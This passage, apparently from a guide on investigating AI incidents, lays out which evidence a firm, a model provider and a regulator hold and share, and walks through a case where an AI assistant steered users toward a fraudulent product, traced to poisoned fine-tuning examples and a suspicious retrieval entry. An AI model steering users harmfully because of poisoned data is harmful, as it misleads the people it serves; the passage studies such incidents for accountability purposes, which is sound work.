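| Firm | Results of its analysis, and its incident report | The same employee, who logs every copy that leaves the firm | Provider: the results of its tests on the fine-tuning data |
| Provider | Results of tests on earlier checkpoints and training data | The same employee | Firm: complete contexts for a sample of the bad conversations |
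| Regulator | Files from both companies, checked against the manifests | Case officer, or the laboratory that examines them | Provider: supervised access to the original model version |

In Dehghantanha and Homayoun's version, the provider links the steering with high confidence to poisoned examples in the fine-tuning data. The firm finds that a suspicious entry in the retrieval store doesn't reproduce the behaviour by itself and that the policy checks ran as configured. These findings support a conclusion with medium confidence. By the time the regulator runs its experiments, the provider has updated the original model, and the regulator can only test a substitute. It confirms that the harmful pattern was systematic but can't tell whether the cause was in the model or its input.

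An early hold on the model version might have given the regulator a better result, but only if the provider also let the regulator use that version. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* recommends that developers give investigators secure access, for example on the developers' own premises or through a special interface with technical support. Negotiating such access during an investigation could easily take longer than a month, so the firm would do better to write the access terms into the contract before deploying the assistant.

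By the end of the month, the parties should also review their holds. Conversations unrelated to the fraudulent product can return to normal deletion once the firm, the provider and the regulator agree in writing that nobody needs them.
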